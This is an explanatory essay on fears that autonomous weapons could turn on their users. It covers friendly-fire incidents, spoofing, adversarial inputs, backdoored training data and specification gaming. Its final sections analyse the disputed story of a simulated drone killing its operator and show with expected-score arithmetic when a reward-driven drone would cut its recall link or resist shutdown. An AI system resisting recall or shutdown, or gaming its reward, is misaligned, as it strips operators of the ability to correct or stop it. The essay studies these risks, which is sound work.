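# The fear that autonomous weapons could turn against their users or humanity

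## What an autonomous weapon is, and five ways it might turn on people

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, while newspapers tend to call them "killer robots". Armed forces already use some of them, and much of the debate is about whether they can tell civilians from soldiers, and who is responsible for the deaths if they can't. A separate fear is that they might act against the people who use them, or against humanity as a whole.

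That fear is older than the weapons. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920, introduced the word "robot" (from the Czech for forced labour) and the plot still associated with it, in which manufactured workers rise against their makers and leave one human being alive. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, published a more sober warning in the journal *Science*. He argued that a machine could be dangerous without any ill will, because it works too fast for its users to interrupt and pursues exactly the purpose they gave it, which may not be the purpose they really wanted. In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, a military computer network called Skynet becomes intelligent, treats all people as a threat and sets off a nuclear war. Skynet is a poor guide to real weapons, mainly because it combines several different failures in one character.

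### The steps of an attack

An attack has four steps. A sensor detects something, and a person or a program identifies it as, say, a tank. A person or a program then selects that tank as the target, and the weapon engages it, meaning that it applies force. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it selects and engages targets without a person. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, defines them this way, as weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025).

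This definition is based on function, and it is broader than the word "autonomous" suggests, because the weapon does not have to move, learn or plan. A landmine qualifies because pressure on its plate serves to detect, identify and select the target, and then triggers the explosion. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, along with the rapid-fire systems that defend ships against incoming missiles, though the American directive does not cover mines. An aircraft is not an autonomous weapon just because it navigates by itself, and neither is a missile that locks on to a target someone has already picked. An explainer on the Geneva arms talks by A News, a Turkish outlet, noted that not all military drones are autonomous weapons and not all autonomous weapons rely on AI.

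*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover the software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs whole fleets of drones, because targets are increasingly chosen at that level. The ICRC's definition excludes programs that only advise a human commander. The question is under debate in Washington, where a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days. A week later US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks to American and allied troops if a hasty revision cut short weapons testing or curtailed operators' judgement. The definition's scope also matters to the fear of rebellion, since a fault in software that commands a thousand drones could do far more harm than a fault in one of them.

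### One weapon from launch to strike

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), shows that a weapon needs little machinery to meet the definition. It is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that can circle for a long time before it strikes. According to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017), IAI unveiled it in the early 1990s as a weapon against radar installations and mobile missile launchers. The best public description of how it works is in Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023). Watts and Bode compiled it from brochures, press reports and other open material, and they warn that such sources are patchy.

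Before launch, the crew sets the area the Harpy will circle and the radio frequencies its seeker will scan for. They fire it from a canister on a truck, and it has a range of about 200 kilometres and can stay up for nine hours. Once it reaches the area, the munition homes in on any radar transmitting on one of those frequencies and destroys it, and no operator needs to be watching. IAI advertises the weapon as "Fully Autonomous" and promotes the fact that crews can launch it without knowing where the target is. Operators can also programme a later version, the Harpy NG, to attack a secondary target or ditch in a chosen place if it fails to find its first target.

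The human sets the area, the frequencies, the moment of launch and, in the newer model, the fallback, while the weapon determines which radar it destroys, and exactly where and when. This division is typical. The ICRC writes in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, a web summary of its position, that the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know" the specific target.

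*On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018) describes the change in terms of logic. For centuries a soldier pointed at a particular thing and fired. With an autonomous weapon, someone writes a rule beforehand, and whatever fits the rule becomes the target. A friendly radar transmitting on a listed frequency inside the area would fit the rule as well as an enemy one, unless the weapon had been given a way to tell them apart. Ganascia and colleagues point out that this kind of recognition software also cannot assess what surrounds the target, such as whether civilians are nearby.

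### How much the human still does

Specialists describe human involvement by a person's place in a decision "loop." A human in the loop approves each attack. A human on the loop watches and can veto an attack, which otherwise goes ahead. With the human out of the loop, the weapon runs from activation to impact without human approval or supervision. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" most closely to its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. A supervised weapon still counts as autonomous, even though a human can veto its attacks.

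The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is narrow. Under the American directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if the operator picks a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, even if the weapon then chooses which tank to hit. If the operator sends the same munition to find any tank of a certain model, it becomes autonomous, because a model is not a specific group. Just Security describes a case that is harder to classify, in which a swarm of drones takes off against a formation that a scout saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one under the original order.

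The hardware alone doesn't show whether a weapon is autonomous. IAI sells a smaller Harpy, the Mini Harpy, with both a fully autonomous mode and one that keeps a person in the loop. The company told Janes that operators can call off an attack at any stage (*IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*). The American firm Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that a person makes the final call on each target. A 2021 United Nations report on the Libyan war led some analysts to conclude that the Turkish Kargu-2 had attacked retreating fighters with no human involved, but the manufacturer rejects that description. Someone watching footage of a strike usually can't tell which mode the operator had chosen.

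The ICRC finds that a human operator who can intervene supervises almost all current autonomous weapons in real time, and that armed forces generally aim them at objects such as missiles, radars and warships. But the operator needs enough time and a working radio link to intervene. If the link is jammed, the operator can no longer stop the weapon, or the drone crashes. This gives armies at war an obvious reason to want weapons that can complete an attack alone. Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence has described as carrying out the whole attack sequence with no operator, seems to be a product of that pressure.

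CSIS nevertheless maintains that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy, though it considers Russia the closest. The disagreement is partly about definitions. CSIS means a system that is given a goal and chooses the route, target and method of attack itself. The Harpy, which is more than thirty years old, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition but falls far short of CSIS's. Whether a weapon could rebel depends greatly on which kind of autonomy people mean.

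### Some terms from AI

Narrow AI can do only one kind of task, such as recognising vehicles in video. General-purpose AI, meaning today's large models and the agents that developers build on them, can handle many kinds. Military interest now extends to general-purpose AI as well. Just Security mentions a dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would match or exceed humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions differ, as do views on how near it is.

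Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Loss of control is a situation in which the responsible people can no longer stop, correct or contain what a system does. Many writers treat the two as nearly the same thing, usually with a very capable AI in mind. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they list four requirements: people must be able to set and change their goals, they need a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, they need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, and the parts of the system must work toward the same goals. Misalignment undermines only the last of these. An officer who cannot call back a munition because the radio is dead has lost control of it, even if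 the munition has no intelligence at all. Chin and colleagues argue that people can likewise lose control to AI systems far below superintelligence.

### Five different claims

People who fear that weapons will "turn against us" may have any of five events in mind. To tell these apart, it helps to ask whether the machine needs a goal of its own and whether it needs general intelligence.

A system can have a goal, in the weak sense used here, without any awareness. It compares the actions open to it by how far each would advance some objective, and takes the one that scores best. A chess program has a goal in this sense. The Harpy, as Watts and Bode describe it, hardly does, since a matching signal triggers the attack and there are no alternatives to compare. Ganascia and colleagues fairly complain that the phrase "killer robot" suggests something stronger, an intention to kill and even an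 awareness of that intention, which in their view it made no sense to attribute to any machine at the current stage of the science. They add that nobody speaks of a "killer missile", though missiles kill people.

| What happens | Who is harmed | Goal of its own? | General intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon hits its own side by mistake | The user's troops, allies, bystanders | No | No |
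| An enemy takes the weapon over | Whomever the enemy chooses, probably the user first | No; the goal is the enemy's | No |
| The weapon pursues a goal its users did not mean, and may resist recall | Its operators and anyone in its way | Yes, in the weaker sense | No, but it must be able to plan |
| Many weapons interact and start a war nobody chose | Soldiers and civilians on all sides | No | No |
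| A general AI uses weapons against humanity | Potentially everyone | Yes | Yes |

Mistakes are the most ordinary of these and the best documented. The Pentagon calls them "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. One stated aim of its directive is to make them rarer and less harmful. A coding error or a badly designed control panel is enough to cause one.

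The same directive covers capture by an enemy, listing cyber-attacks, supply-chain tampering, jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) among the causes of failure. In this case there is real hostile intent behind the weapon, and it comes from a human. The enemy may not need to break into the software, because a decoy that satisfies the rule for picking targets gives the enemy some control over what the weapon hits.

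A weapon with the wrong goal is Wiener's machine, and it is the first on the list that could fairly be called rebellious. Suppose a weapon chooses its actions by how many targets it expects to destroy. A recall order would lower that number, so if the weapon can avoid the order, doing so becomes another option with a good score. This requires no resentment, but the weapon does need a model of how the order would affect its score and a means of acting on that model. A device that matches radio frequencies has neither. The American directive includes a relevant precaution, requiring that people be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour.

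Runaway interaction is unusual because it can happen even when every weapon works as its makers intended. The trouble comes from how fast the weapons react to one another, and writers on the subject call the result a flash war. The ICRC lists unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's, among the dangers that autonomous weapons pose to civilians.

The hostile general AI is the Skynet scenario, and unlike the others it hardly depends on the weapons themselves. The AI is hostile and does the planning, and the weapons are its tools. They need not be autonomous, since an AI that had seized the controls of remotely piloted drones could fire those just as well. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore not remove the danger, and armies could field thousands of them without creating it, so long as no such AI existed.

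## How weapons hit their own side through error or capture by an enemy

A weapon can kill its own users without having a goal, either because something in it fails or because an enemy exploits it. Failures are much better documented, because armed forces hold inquiries into them. Investigators have found faults at very different points between the sensor and the explosion, often several in the same incident.

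### Two mechanical failures

On the night of 24 October 1944, the American submarine USS Tang was attacking a Japanese convoy in the Formosa Strait and had two of its twenty-four torpedoes left. According to the U.S. Navy's war damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, the crew spent about an hour checking both, drawing them partly out of their tubes, inspecting the gyroscopes and confirming that the steering mechanism moved freely. The first then ran straight towards a crippled transport. The second curved sharply left as soon as it was out of the tube, and kept turning. Tang went to emergency speed and tried to swing clear, but the torpedo struck it near the stern about twenty seconds after being fired. Seventy-eight men died, and the Japanese captured the nine survivors.

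The torpedo's steering failed after Tang's crew had correctly identified and chosen a target. The exploder armed itself after roughly 200 yards and went off on any impact, so it could not distinguish Tang's hull from the transport's, and the crew could not stop the torpedo once it was in the water. The Navy had evidence that another submarine, USS Tullibee, had sunk in the same way seven months earlier, and it was developing a device to prevent circular runs. The torpedo hardly counts as an autonomous weapon, since people chose its target, but an autonomous torpedo would also have steering gear that could fail in the same way.

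The first newspaper reports of a 2007 accident in South Africa made it sound like a robot running amok. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "wildly swinging computerised" anti-aircraft gun that sprayed hundreds of shells around its firing position until its magazines were empty. The defence minister gave parliament a different account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). On 12 October, eight 35-millimetre Oerlikon guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, at the Lohatla training centre. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired a short burst down the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring fifteen. Later accounts of the burst range from eight shells in two seconds (*Software acquitted*, Engelbrecht,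 2008) to twenty in an eighth of a second (*Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs*, Mail & Guardian, 2007), far fewer than the hundreds first reported.

The crews had set their guns to manual that day, so they aimed at the target and then clamped the barrel in place. In electric mode, a computer would have kept the barrels within preset boundaries. A board of inquiry traced the accident to a mechanical break where the hand-drive selector met the gearbox that turns the gun sideways. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that the board also found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

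The army board and the police both ruled out software and human negligence, but Richard Young, a defence IT executive whom Engelbrecht quotes, was sure that somebody had been negligent. According to the information he had, the gun lacked the end-stops that would have kept it within its arc and disconnected its power. Outsiders had trouble judging this because the army had completed its report but not released it. The Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) reported that an opposition party was still demanding publication a week before the minister announced the findings. On the public evidence, Lohatla is a better example of how one defect can go unnoticed in a large part of a fleet than of the risks of autonomy, about which it reveals almost nothing.

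### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air defence system is more relevant to the fear, because a computer classifies the targets. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley worked with the system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he reports that one of the contractor's engineers told him the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is more cluttered and objects are much easier to misidentify.

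In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot missile destroyed it, killing the pilot and the navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British board of inquiry, and they make a long chain:

- Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, partly by how they fly. Its criteria covered the many types available worldwide, when the board thought they should have covered only the known Iraqi threat. A descending Tornado fitted them.
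- The battery sent the aircraft an IFF query ("identification friend or foe", a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically) and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit showed it.
- Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace.
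- The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The board lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, by which it means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. The crew launched the missile, so by the usual definitions there were humans in the loop.

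After this accident, commanders added a check before firing. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In April, Hawley writes, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, and had either forgotten or never known that in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire. The first available launcher fired. Its missile flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, switched on its seeker and hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

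The Army asked Hawley's laboratory to explain Patriot's friendly fire incidents. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, attributes much of the problem to automation bias, which he defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. People with this bias monitor the machine badly and accept its recommendations without thinking. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the developers did not fully correct this, and operators' training did not cover it. An Army briefing obtained by Government Executive (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003) also blamed twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which officers lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air.

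Hawley puts little of the blame on the crews, who did what the Army had taught them. He also doubts that better people would have solved the problem, because humans are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. The general who commissioned the study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". If Hawley is right, a person on the loop may add much less safety than the phrase suggests, and a supervised weapon with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic.

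Hawley had a stake in this explanation, because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992 and the events seemed to prove him right. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a separate panel of Pentagon advisers, came to similar conclusions. It found that the operating protocol was largely automatic, that operators had learned to trust the software, and that the encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly", as it already had in many exercises. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles did any damage.

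### Why a small error rate can mean many wrong attacks

Both shootdowns happened when nearly all the traffic in the sky was friendly. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in thirty days, compared with those nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Two of the eleven engagements that American Patriot units made in the whole campaign destroyed friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%, although this was only about one aircraft lost per 20,000 sorties.

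A weapon that has to pick a few enemies out of a large crowd can often attack the wrong target even if it rarely misidentifies an object. Suppose a system detects 1,000 objects, of which 50 are hostile. It recognises 95% of the hostile ones and mistakes 2% of the other 950 for enemies. It therefore attacks 47 or 48 enemies and 19 friends or civilians. About 29% of its attacks are wrong, although it classifies about 98% of the objects correctly.

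In general, if *H* of *N* detected objects are hostile, and the system recognises a fraction *d* of the hostile ones and misreads a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of its attacks that are wrong is

$$\frac{f(N-H)}{f(N-H)+dH}$$

Only *d* and *f* describe the weapon. *H* depends on where and when somebody uses it, so a manufacturer can't promise a particular share of wrong attacks based on laboratory tests. The table changes one number at a time.

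| Situation | Hostile objects in 1,000 | Right attacks | Wrong attacks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 50 | 47.5 | 19 | 29% |
| Bad weather triples the misreadings, to 6% | 50 | 47.5 | 57 | 55% |
| The enemy has mostly withdrawn | 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |

The weapon is exactly as accurate in the last row as in the first. A person who checked each proposed attack could reject many of the wrong ones, but the Patriot crews had learned not to check.

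### Learned recognition and changed conditions

People had written Patriot's criteria as rules, so the British board could read them and judge them too broad. Image recognition in newer weapons mostly works by learning instead. Engineers show a program many labelled pictures, and the program adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down what a tank looks like, so the program learns whatever separated the tanks from everything else in those pictures, which may include the season, the camera angle or the colour of the ground.

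It can therefore do well on test pictures that resemble the training pictures and then fail when conditions change, for instance when snow covers the vehicles or their crews weld metal cages on top. Even a weapon that recognized every type of vehicle perfectly could attack its own side, just as the Harpy could attack a friendly radar that fits its rule. Both armies in Ukraine drive T-72 tanks, and a weapon needs other information to tell whose they are, such as an identification signal or a reliable map of where its own forces are, both of which failed over Kuwait.

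A program may misidentify something unfamiliar with high confidence, and so fail to hold fire. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an experiment on programs that were about as good as people at naming objects in photographs. Researchers found images that looked to a human like static or wavy lines, but which the programs identified as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of the original American directive on autonomous weapons, accepts that mistakes are inevitable. These ones trouble him because no person would have made them, so an operator has little chance of predicting where the program will go wrong.

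This evidence comes from laboratory tests in which researchers deliberately looked for images that would fool the programs. It shows that a program can confidently misidentify an image, but not how often this would happen in battle. No armed force seems to have published an inquiry nearly as thorough as the Tornado inquiry into a friendly-fire death caused by machine-learned recognition. Such deaths may be rare, or there may be no such inquiry only because the weapons are new and the armies using them are still at war.

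Conventional software has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Scharre recounts that when eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Nobody had tested how the software would handle the crossing. He gives an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at those lower rates, a program of 20 million lines, roughly the size he gives for the F-35 fighter's software, would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, though most would presumably be harmless. NASA got the space shuttle's code down to zero errors, but that code was only about 500,000 lines long and took teams of engineers to check.

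### How an enemy could redirect a weapon

An enemy who wants to use a weapon against its owners can interfere with its navigation, sensors or training, or with the people who built it. The evidence is uneven, and much of it comes from vehicles and consumer goods.

Of the ways an enemy might misdirect an autonomous weapon, sending it false navigation signals, or spoofing, is the best established. A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from faint radio signals, so counterfeit signals can make it calculate the wrong position. A weapon ordered to attack anything of a certain kind inside a certain area might then attack in a different area, perhaps one full of its own troops. In 2013 researchers from the University of Texas, with the owner's permission, used false GPS signals to draw a large yacht off course in the Mediterranean while its instruments showed nothing wrong. The evidence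 for the best-known military claim is weaker. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, and an Iranian engineer said his side had used spoofing to trick it into landing, but American officials blamed a malfunction. The yacht test shows that spoofing can divert a vehicle outside the laboratory. It is reasonable to infer that spoofing could also make an autonomous weapon attack its own side, but there is no well-documented case of this.

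An enemy can use deceptive inputs to mislead a weapon's target recognition. Armies have used dummy tanks and false radio traffic for generations, and Scharre calls the equivalent trick against a predictable machine "behavioral hacking". An ordinary decoy only makes the weapon waste itself on a false target. To cause friendly fire, the enemy has to make a real friendly object look hostile or lure the weapon toward one, which is harder. An enemy may be able to fool learned recognition in subtler ways. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few stickers on a stop sign and got a road-sign program to read it as a speed limit sign, both in the laboratory and from a moving car. They had studied the program closely, which an enemy may not be able to do with a weapon.

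An enemy could also tamper with the training data. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained a road-sign program on data that they had partly falsified. It read ordinary signs correctly but identified a stop sign with a particular small sticker as a speed limit sign. A military recognition program could similarly be trained to misidentify friendly vehicles only when a chosen mark is in view. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, since testers would have no reason to show the program the mark. The only public evidence that this could work on weapons comes from laboratory experiments.

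A compromised supplier could do all of this and more, because the buyer accepts the fault along with the product. The clearest real example did not involve AI. In September 2024, thousands of pagers that the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah had bought for its members exploded almost simultaneously, killing at least a dozen people and injuring thousands. Israeli intelligence had infiltrated the supply chain and hidden explosives in the pagers. Hezbollah had switched to pagers because it believed Israel could track mobile phones too easily.

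The pagers also show how far a single compromise can spread when everyone carries the same equipment. Software makes that spread even easier. Scharre cites two hackers who revealed in 2015 that they could remotely take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars while the cars were on the road. They demonstrated this on one Jeep, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles because the others had the same flaw.

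An autonomous munition that needs no radio link is harder for an enemy to jam or hijack, but with nobody monitoring it, a flight to the wrong area might go unnoticed.

### Scharre's argument, and the reply that people do it too

Scharre's main argument concerns how much harm an autonomous weapon that works properly most of the time could do after a first mistake, before somebody corrected it. That depends on its warhead, speed, ammunition and range, and on how long people take to intervene. The crew of a semi-autonomous weapon can refuse the next shot if it sees that it has hit the wrong vehicle. In the worst case, an unsupervised autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons of its type may do the same if they share the flaw. Scharre calls the result "mass fratricide".

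Scharre compares the Harpy, a radar-hunting weapon that destroys itself when it strikes, with a hypothetical drone that does the same job but returns afterwards. A Harpy that attacks a friendly radar by mistake can hit only one. With the same sensor and the same faulty targeting rule, a drone carrying six missiles could destroy six of its owners' radars.

Scharre argues that a human in the loop can limit the damage when a weapon fails. He does not claim that the human prevents the first error, since the crew will often learn that the system is failing only after it has failed. The Patriot record fits this fairly well. After a battery shot down the Tornado, people changed the procedure, and although the change was a bad one, the batteries did not go on to fire all their missiles at coalition aircraft. The extreme case in Scharre's argument is still an extrapolation. The nearest thing to it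 in the public record is the false story that a gun at Lohatla fired until its magazines were empty.

People also kill their own side by mistake. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two U.S. Army helicopters over northern Iraq, looked at them, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot both down, killing 26 people. During the 2003 campaign, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot believed to be an enemy missile site. The U.S. Army reported no casualties. Machine error contributed to this incident too, since the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter first, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. In the Future of Life Institute interview *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre describes the more hopeful view that autonomous weapons might one day avoid human mistakes in war, much as self-driving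 cars might prevent accidents.

That may well be true on average, but his worry is about the size of the worst accident. Suppose 100 human crews each have a 1% chance of wrongly attacking their own side during a campaign, independently of the others, while 100 identical autonomous weapons share a flaw that has a 0.5% chance of appearing and would make all of them attack wrongly. On average, the crews would make one wrong attack per campaign and the machines half of one, so the machines are safer by that measure. But the machines have a 1 in 200 chance of making a hundred wrong attacks in one campaign, while the crews would practically never make even ten, so a commander might reasonably prefer the crews.

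Real crews, though, do not make mistakes independently. The Patriot operators of 2003 had all learned the same doctrine of trusting the system, which was a shared flaw much like a bug. Weapons that share a flaw also don't all meet the conditions that trigger it at the same moment. The difference between people and machines is therefore smaller than in the example, but nobody has the data to say how much smaller.

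Keeping people closely involved is not always safer. Although Hawley criticises Patriot, he accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm human operators, and that only a highly automated defence would be likely to work against one. After 2003, the Army added checks before firing and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

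The U.S. Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, ended the shootdowns in Iraq after the loss of the F/A-18 by forbidding the units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This more or less took Patriot out of the war, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came. Commanders could give this order because the batteries were at known locations with people inside them, but it could not have reached a munition already in the air without a working radio.

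## How a weapon given a goal could act against its operator

Even with a working radio link, a recall could fail if the weapon chooses its actions according to a score and returning would lower that score. There is no documented case of this happening, and the best-known story on the subject, about a drone that killed its operator, was a thought experiment. The evidence that it could happen comes from computer games, some mathematics and tests on language models.

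### How reward shapes what a machine does

In reinforcement learning, a program starts by acting more or less at random, usually in a simulation. Code written by its engineers awards points for certain results. After each attempt, the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. After enough attempts, the program may play a game or fly an aircraft extremely well.

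Suppose engineers train a simulated drone by giving it points for each missile launcher it destroys. They also want it to obey orders, avoid hospitals and come home, but it won't learn to do any of this unless doing so affects the score. Training makes any action that raises the score more likely, whether that action is a well-timed turn or something that would horrify the engineers.

A program can learn to act against its operator by chance, if it tries such an action during training and scores well afterwards. It can also find such an action by planning, which requires a model that predicts the results of each action. A program that plans may do something nobody saw it do in training.

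Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its author did not want. Scharre gives a favourite example in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023). In Tetris, the player loses when the falling bricks pile up to the top. A program that was bad at the game learned to pause it just before the last brick fell, so it never lost. Scharre calls the program a reinforcement learner, but he seems to mean a planning program that the computer scientist Tom Murphy published in 2013. It inferred from a recording of a person's play which numbers in the game's memory should go up, then searched for button presses that would raise them. It paused because every other button led to a loss.

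Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system meets new conditions and pursues a different goal from the one its trainers intended. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported a clear case in CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program still cleared the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The score correctly rewarded the program only for reaching the coin, but going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and the program had learned to go right.

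A drone could learn the wrong rule about recalls in the same way. If every training flight ended with a recall after the last target had gone, "return when told" and "return when no targets are left" would get the same score. The engineers would find out which rule the drone had learned when a commander first called it back early. They would need to add early recalls to the training, since changing the score would not help much.

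### The story of the drone that killed its operator

*Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, by Robinson and Bridgewater, reports a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In its account, a simulated drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human gave the final go or no-go. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes told it not to. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. After the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that relayed the operator's orders.

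No one has shown that any of this happened. After the story spread widely, an Air Force spokesperson said on 2 June that the service had run no such simulation (Air Force Times, 2023). Hamilton told the Society that he had misspoken and that the "simulation" was a thought experiment from outside the military. He still called the result a "plausible outcome" that no one needed an experiment to foresee. Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force and its partners had run, and had no details of where the thought experiment came from (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

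The story therefore depends on its reasoning, which is partly sound. If the drone earns points for every destroyed site, whether or not the operator approves, then his refusals keep it from earning points. But killing him helps only if the drone can fire without his answer, as it could if it attacked unless somebody vetoed the attack. If it needed a "go" for each shot, it could earn no more points after his death, and Hamilton's description of the human's role sounds more like this arrangement.

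The simulation would also have to let the drone hit the operator, and his death would have to end the vetoes. A drone that learned by trial and error would need to have attacked him by chance during training, while one that planned would need a model of where its orders came from. Engineers building a simulation to practise attacks on missile sites might well have left all of that out.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who set up the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he didn't think the incident could have happened as described. He expected the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons to catch anything like it. Scharre was also sceptical. He said that reinforcement learning systems often do surprising things, but usually because they take directions literally or find a flaw in the reward, and rarely because they understand their situation and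 turn on whoever controls them.

The communication tower may be the most useful part of the story. After the trainers penalised the one bad action they had seen, the weapon switched to another way of getting the same points.

### What a recall costs in points

A drone that scores points for destroying targets can have an incentive to cut its commander's radio link. Suppose it scores 10 points per target and would destroy six more, on average, if it were not recalled, for an expected 60 points. There is a 0.3 probability that its commander will recall it before it destroys any of them. If it leaves the link alone and obeys, its expected score is 0.7 × 60, or 42. If it cuts the link, its expected score is 60, less any points lost to extra fuel use, delay or penalties. Cutting the link therefore raises its expected score as long as those losses total less than 18 points.

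In general, if *V* is the expected value of carrying on, *p* the probability of a recall and *c* the cost of preventing it, a drone that maximises its score prevents the recall whenever

$$pV > c$$

The drone has more incentive to cut the link the more successful it is and the more often commanders recall it. If the chance of a recall doubles to 0.6, cutting the link is worth 36 points. A cautious commander, who calls drones back at the first doubt, would give the drone a stronger incentive to cut the link than a reckless commander would.

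The engineers could subtract 20 points for cutting the link. That would be enough with six targets left, but not with eight, when a recall would cost the drone 24 points on average. Also, the penalty covers only the actions that somebody thought to list. Another remedy is to compensate the drone for being recalled, but the amount has to be exactly right:

| Points awarded on recall | Expected score if the drone leaves the link alone | Expected score if it cuts the link | What pays |
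|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 60 | Cutting the link |
| 40 | 54 | 60 | Cutting the link, but by less |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | Neither |
| 80 | 66 | 60 | Getting recalled |

With 80 points on offer, the drone scores best by provoking a recall, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Elliott Thornley (2024) proved more generally that, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences, the agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects to do better by staying on, and will try to get it pressed if it expects to do better by being off.

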